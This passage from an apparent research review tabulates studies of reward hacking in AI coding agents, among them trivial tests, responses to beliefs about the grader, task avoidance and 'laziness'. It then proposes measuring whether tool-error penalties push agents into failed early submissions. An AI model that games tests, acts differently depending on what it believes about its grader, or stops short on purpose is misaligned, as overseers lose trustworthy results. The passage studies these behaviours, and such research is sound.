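| Farquhar and colleagues | Which step received credit for a reward | Trivial tests and hidden-test scores |
| Jackson and colleagues | Reward for avoiding a task or an edit | Share of responses with edits |
| Højmark and colleagues | Amount of reinforcement learning | Response to beliefs about the grader |
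| Anthropic, on Haiku 4.5 | Information about the context window, and other changes | "Laziness", without figures |

Some of the missing evidence may be fairly easy to collect. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains coding agents with penalties for long responses and tool errors, and compares versions with different penalties while leaving the tools and the reward for passing the tests unchanged. An agent risks a tool error whenever it takes another turn instead of stopping. If the chance of an error is 20% and the penalty is 0.25, the maximum allowed per turn, the extra turn brings an average penalty of 0.05, which could act like a small negative living reward. Counting the failed submissions that each version made with budget remaining would show whether it does.
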